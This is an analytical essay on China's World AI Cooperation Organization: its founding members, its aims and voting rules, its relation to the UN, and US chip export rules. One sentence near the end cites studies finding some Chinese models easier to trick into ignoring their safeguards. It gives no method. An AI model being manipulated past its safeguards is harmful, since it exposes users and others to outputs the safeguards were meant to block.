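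Premier Li gave few details when he proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reported that Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, China and 28 other countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

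The founders of the global AI cooperation body included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

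No Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among WAICO's founders, and India's World expected none to join. Some observers see WAICO as an offshoot of the BRICS group, whose members issued a statement on AI governance in 2025. But Kapoor and Saad wrote that the launch could pose a dilemma for India, a BRICS member that has yet to develop AI of its own and is wary of depending on anyone else's.

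Safety is one of WAICO's four purposes. The others, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, are making AI available to all, creating a non-discriminatory environment for its development, and narrowing the gap in access. Safety is less prominent among the organization's six functions, which are matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, aligning rules and standards, supporting open source, promoting global governance in step with the UN, and working with other organizations. The functions don't include testing models, investigating accidents or monitoring developers, although members could take up such work when they align their rules. Like the UN resolution, the WAICO Agreement covers only civilian AI.

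| | Initiative (2023) | UN resolution (2024) | WAICO Agreement (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal rights to develop and use AI | Equal opportunities; technology transfer on agreed terms | AI available to all |
| Restrictions | Opposition to monopolies, exclusive groups and coercive measures | Concern about actions that break international law; a non-discriminatory business environment | A non-discriminatory environment for AI development |
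| Safety | Risk-based testing, human control | Safe, secure and trustworthy civilian AI | Joint handling of risks from civilian AI |
| Role of the UN | Discussions about a new institution | Central role in development cooperation | Convergence with the UN process |

"Non-discriminatory" appears in both of the later texts, and Xi used it again at the APEC summit in November 2026. The word is convenient for Beijing because it can cite the ban on chip sales to China as an obvious case of discrimination, while other governments can sign the text without accusing anyone.

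WAICO may also be much smaller than its list of signatories suggests, because the Agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members, two would make a quorum, and Magliveras warned that the organization would then become a bilateral arrangement. In a larger WAICO, members would seek consensus first and otherwise decide by two-thirds of those voting. By his account, these rules give China no veto, so other members could outvote it. China may gain more influence through money than through votes, since WAICO can accept contributions beyond members' dues from other governments, companies and individuals if its Council approves.

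### Why Beijing also wants the UN in charge

Chinese officials say the UN should have the central role in governing AI. In 2024, Fu Cong called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". Guo Jiakun repeated the call for a central UN role in September 2026 while praising the new talks with Washington as an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

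China has practical reasons for preferring the UN. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority, and China has a veto in the Security Council. Insisting on the UN also lets Beijing argue against rules written by the G7 and other Western groups that most countries can't join.

*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, argues that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution gives reason to doubt that it can. Basu says the resolution connects AI with national sovereignty, but the text never uses the word "sovereignty" and mentions human rights several times. The Assembly also supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in development cooperation, a much smaller role than Beijing wants the UN to have in AI governance.

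WAICO need not compete with the UN. Basu expected Beijing to use it to build agreement among friendly governments and then coordinate their positions at the UN. China and Zambia already co-chair a UN Group of Friends on AI capacity-building that includes eighty countries and UN entities. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European think tank CEIAS, CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová likewise thought WAICO might give China a "standing constituency" for its UN positions.

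The two aims would conflict if WAICO began to write binding rules. Magliveras pointed out that the UN's current efforts, including the Global Dialogue that first met in July 2026, can't produce binding law. If WAICO produced binding rules, he argued, they could become a foundation for any later UN instrument. Governments outside WAICO would then have to negotiate over rules drafted by a China-led group, and Beijing objects to Western clubs on the same grounds.

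Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, told CEIAS that China doesn't need WAICO to replace existing forums, because members could get used to Beijing's approach in WAICO and promote it elsewhere. He added that China prefers UN processes limited to governments over those that also include companies and civil society.

### What the members want

Governments gave reasons for joining WAICO that had little to do with chip controls. Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, said it marked a move from declarations to practical collaboration. He also wanted to help guide global governance and to see regulation that did not slow innovation, according to El Financiero's *La ‘guerra fría’ de la IA* (2026). Ethiopia's technology ministry spoke of digital transformation and global partnerships, according to Addamah's *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as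 Founding Member* (2026).

Beijing's message already differed from its partners' requests in 2023. Two days before Xi announced the Initiative, Kairat Sarybay, who heads a 28-member Asian security forum, said he hoped China could help with technology. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quoted him under a headline about the American "blockade", which the quoted words did not mention.

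For most poor countries, American export controls are not the main obstacle. The General Assembly described the lack of connectivity and skills as a fundamental challenge for many of them. A university in Laos that can't afford a few dozen advanced chips, or the electricity to run them, gains little if Washington lifts its rules on China. Russia, Cuba and Iran, by contrast, are under American sanctions and have their own reasons to condemn coercive measures. The November 2026 limits on rented computing power also apply to Russian and Iranian companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

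Critics conclude that WAICO's members mostly want technology and funding. Blablová wrote that WAICO's attractiveness lies "precisely in its potential to offer AI capabilities", and that it mostly seemed to repackage what China was already doing with individual countries. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese AI products selectively and attended Chinese seminars, but had not endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push or backed its new institutions. The signing in July made his point about institutions out of date. His doubt about support for the diplomatic push still seems right, since governments also sign texts that suit Washington. On 2 September, G20 ministers, including China's, agreed a statement in favour of pro-innovation policy. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented the statement as the start of an American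 answer to WAICO.

Support from governments that want technology still has some value. Asia Times argued that countries used to following others' AI rules should accept an invitation to help write them, even if Beijing has shaped it to its own interests. It added that members would want to see results. Wider access to the technology is also a large part of what Beijing asks members to endorse, so a government that joins for training and computing power accepts some of the message, without agreeing that American policy is the reason it lacks them.

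There is less evidence that members have acted on the warning about risk. Blablová cited studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western models. She wrote that WAICO could make AI safer in the many countries that use these models if it encouraged stricter testing.

### The countries named in the November rule

The American chip rule of November 2026 gave Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil a grievance of their own, because it requires local companies to get licences but exempts those headquartered in the United States. Most analysts expected Malaysia to lose the most because it had gained the most from the region's data centre boom, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Beijing had appealed to these countries when it accused Washington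 of interfering in their trade with China.

In their first reported remarks, neither Singapore nor Malaysia repeated China's charge. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that his government could help American officials check how companies in Singapore use chips. He added that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against businesses that used the country to evade them. The next day Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

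Governments that comply with the US rule on chip exports don't necessarily agree with Washington. Under the rule, the US may restrict imports or blacklist companies if a country tolerates evasion. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021 and depends on American chips to keep that business, so its government has good reason to keep any objection quiet. It also agreed with China in April 2025 to deepen cooperation on AI (Xiong 2026, *Riding the wave of innovation*). Some analysts told CNA that the rule gave Southeast Asia a chance to improve its standing with investors (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*).

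Brazil and Indonesia signed the WAICO Agreement four months before the American rule appeared. Membership didn't protect them from it, and China, which is short of advanced chips itself, can't easily replace what they may lose. But Brazil was already expanding its ties with China in cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). Being treated as a smuggling risk gives Brazil another reason to strengthen those ties. Rules that reach other countries' own companies are more likely than any Chinese text to make their governments take up Beijing's complaint.
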